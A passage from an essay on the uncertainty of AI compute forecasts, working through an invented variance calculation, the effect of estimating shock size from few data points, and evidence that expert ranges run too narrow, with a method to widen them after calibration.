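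Suppose, as an invented value, that *K*, the size of a typical yearly shock, is 0.25. Such a shock would turn growth of 2.2 times a year into 2.8 or 1.7. With six data points on yearly growth (*m*) and a forecast four years ahead (τ), the variance is

$$0.25^2 \times \left(4 + \frac{16}{6}\right) = 0.417$$

The standard deviation is 0.65, so the 90% interval extends a factor of about 2.9 in each direction. If the forecaster knew the true trend, the second term would be zero and the factor would be 2.3.

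Even the factor of 2.9 applies only if the forecaster knows *K*. If *K* also has to be estimated from the same six changes, the t-distribution applies again and the factor becomes 3.7. The invented forecast for 2030 had a factor of 2.4, based on a judgement that annual growth was uncertain by 22%. Using 3.7 instead would widen the interval around its median of 1.2 billion H100e from about 0.5–2.8 billion to about 0.3–4.3 billion.

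A typical shock of 0.25 may be too low for compute. The growth of quarterly additions fell from about 6 times in 2023 to 2.5 times afterwards, a change of 0.88 on the logarithmic scale, or three and a half times the typical shock. The surge after ChatGPT may have been a one-off, but a forecaster who leaves it out should at least say so, because the remaining history is very short and unusually smooth.

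#### Experts' ranges are usually too narrow

People who set ranges by judgement tend to make them too narrow. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared experts' forecasts with those from simple statistical models for six energy technologies. They checked earlier forecasts of each technology's 2019 cost against the actual cost. The experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, and the actual cost fell outside the experts' ranges more often.

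Both the experts and the models underestimated progress for nearly all six technologies. This looks like the compute record and is open to the same objection, since strong policies lowered the cost of several clean technologies at the same time. The models didn't foresee the effect of these policies any better than the experts did. They did better mainly because their forecast ranges were wide enough to allow for surprises.

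Forecasters can correct for overconfidence if they know how often their past intervals contained the true value. Suppose only 70% of a forecaster's 90% intervals did. On a bell curve, 70% of outcomes lie within 1.04 standard deviations of the centre and 90% lie within 1.645, so the intervals need to be 1.6 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. An interval that extended a factor of 1.5 either side of the central estimate would then extend a factor of 1.9.

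Very few compute forecasters have published enough ranges for anyone to measure how often those ranges contain the true value. Epoch AI's specialists had access to revenue figures when they estimated past Blackwell sales, and their intervals still just missed Nvidia's own figure. Someone forecasting future sales has less information, so they should start with a wider range than feels natural and narrow it only if several years of scored forecasts show that their ranges contain the true value more often than their stated confidence level implies.
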